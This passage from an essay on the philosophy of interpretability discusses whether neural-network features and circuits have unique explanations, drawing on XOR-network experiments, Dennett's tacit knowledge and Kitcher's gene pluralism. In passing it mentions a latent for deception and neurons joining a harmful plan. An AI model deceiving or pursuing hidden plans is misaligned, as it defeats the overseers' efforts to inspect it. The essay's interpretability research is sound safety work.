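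The essay's most basic objection comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued that a system can have knowledge without representing it anywhere. The chess program AlphaZero may choose one move over another because it scored better in a search through many later positions. The program then has a variable for its choice but possibly not for the reason behind it. A network could similarly follow a rule because many small circuits together produce the right behaviour. In that case, circuits would be the basic objects, and features would be by-products of some circuits.

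These arguments count mainly against the hope for a complete catalogue. An investigator who finds a latent for deception has learned something even if the network also has tacit knowledge that no latent represents. The arguments also apply to neurons, because a catalogue of readable neurons could list every neuron and might still leave out reasons that exist only in how the neurons work together. Nanda has a similar worry that harmless-looking neurons could take part in a harmful plan.

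### Thousands of explanations for six neurons

A network might also have several correct descriptions. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tested this on a network small enough to search exhaustively, with two hidden layers of three neurons each. The network computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

They first ran every possible circuit without the rest of the network and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. Then they tried to label each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate. A neuron can have more than one possible label. For example, if a neuron adds the two inputs, its activation is 0, 1 or 2. It computes OR if we treat anything above 0.5 as "on", but AND if we treat only values above 1.5 as "on". The labels in a circuit have to fit together all the way to the output, which rules out many choices, but an average of 535.8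 sets of labels per circuit remained, or about 45,500 explanations in total.

Méloux and colleagues also started from algorithms and searched for them in the network. XOR can be computed as "A or B, but not both", or as "A without B, or B without A". They looked for neurons that responded to interventions exactly as the steps of each algorithm would. They found 159 perfect matches, with at least one for each algorithm.

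As the width of the hidden layers rose from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations in the circuit-first search rose from 38 to 910,000. Preferring the simplest explanation did not narrow them to one. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone had 3,209 valid circuits.

These numbers probably overstate the problem for language models. Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in two places as two incompatible explanations, but a network can contain both copies, as the backup heads in GPT-2 small suggest. They also tested each circuit by removing everything outside it at once, and removing those parts in every combination might rule out some of the 85. The number of explanations fell when they trained a network on up to four functions at once, and a language model has to perform far more than four. Still, nobody has shown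 that the problem disappears in larger networks.

### Plural genes and plural features

Kitcher thinks a chromosome has several natural divisions into functional units, which range from groups of three nucleotide pairs to long regions that together shape a visible trait. The right division depends on which function a biologist is studying, and once the biologist has chosen a function, the facts about the cell largely determine where the boundaries lie. Kitcher therefore disagrees both with Goldschmidt, who argued that there is no correct way to divide a chromosome into functional units, and with Goldschmidt's opponents, who defended a single natural division.

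Some of the plurality in interpretability is harmless in this way. An attention head and an SAE latent can both be good units because they help answer different questions, one about how information moves between tokens and the other about what the activations contain. The XOR results are more troubling, because Méloux and colleagues kept the question and the standard of success the same and still got thousands of answers. The variation between random seeds is similar, since the researcher's question doesn't change from one seed to the next. In these cases, the particular units reflect the method at least as much as the network.

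Méloux and colleagues consider whether this matters. Someone who only wants to predict or control a network can use any explanation that works. Physicists use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which start from different basic quantities but make the same predictions. The comparison is less reassuring for safety work, because explanations of a network that agree on every tested input may disagree on a new one.

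Joshi and colleagues recommend reporting everything that the evidence can't tell apart as a single class. The class can shrink when researchers find a new way to interact with the network. In their example, two iron filings look and weigh the same, and only a magnet reveals that one is magnetised. Benzer's K12 bacteria served the same purpose in genetics by making very rare recombination visible. The recommendation would help with the unstable SAE latents in GPT-2, which span much the same subspace in every run. Researchers can report the subspace as a finding about the network and treat the axes within it as their own choice until an intervention can distinguish between sets of axes.
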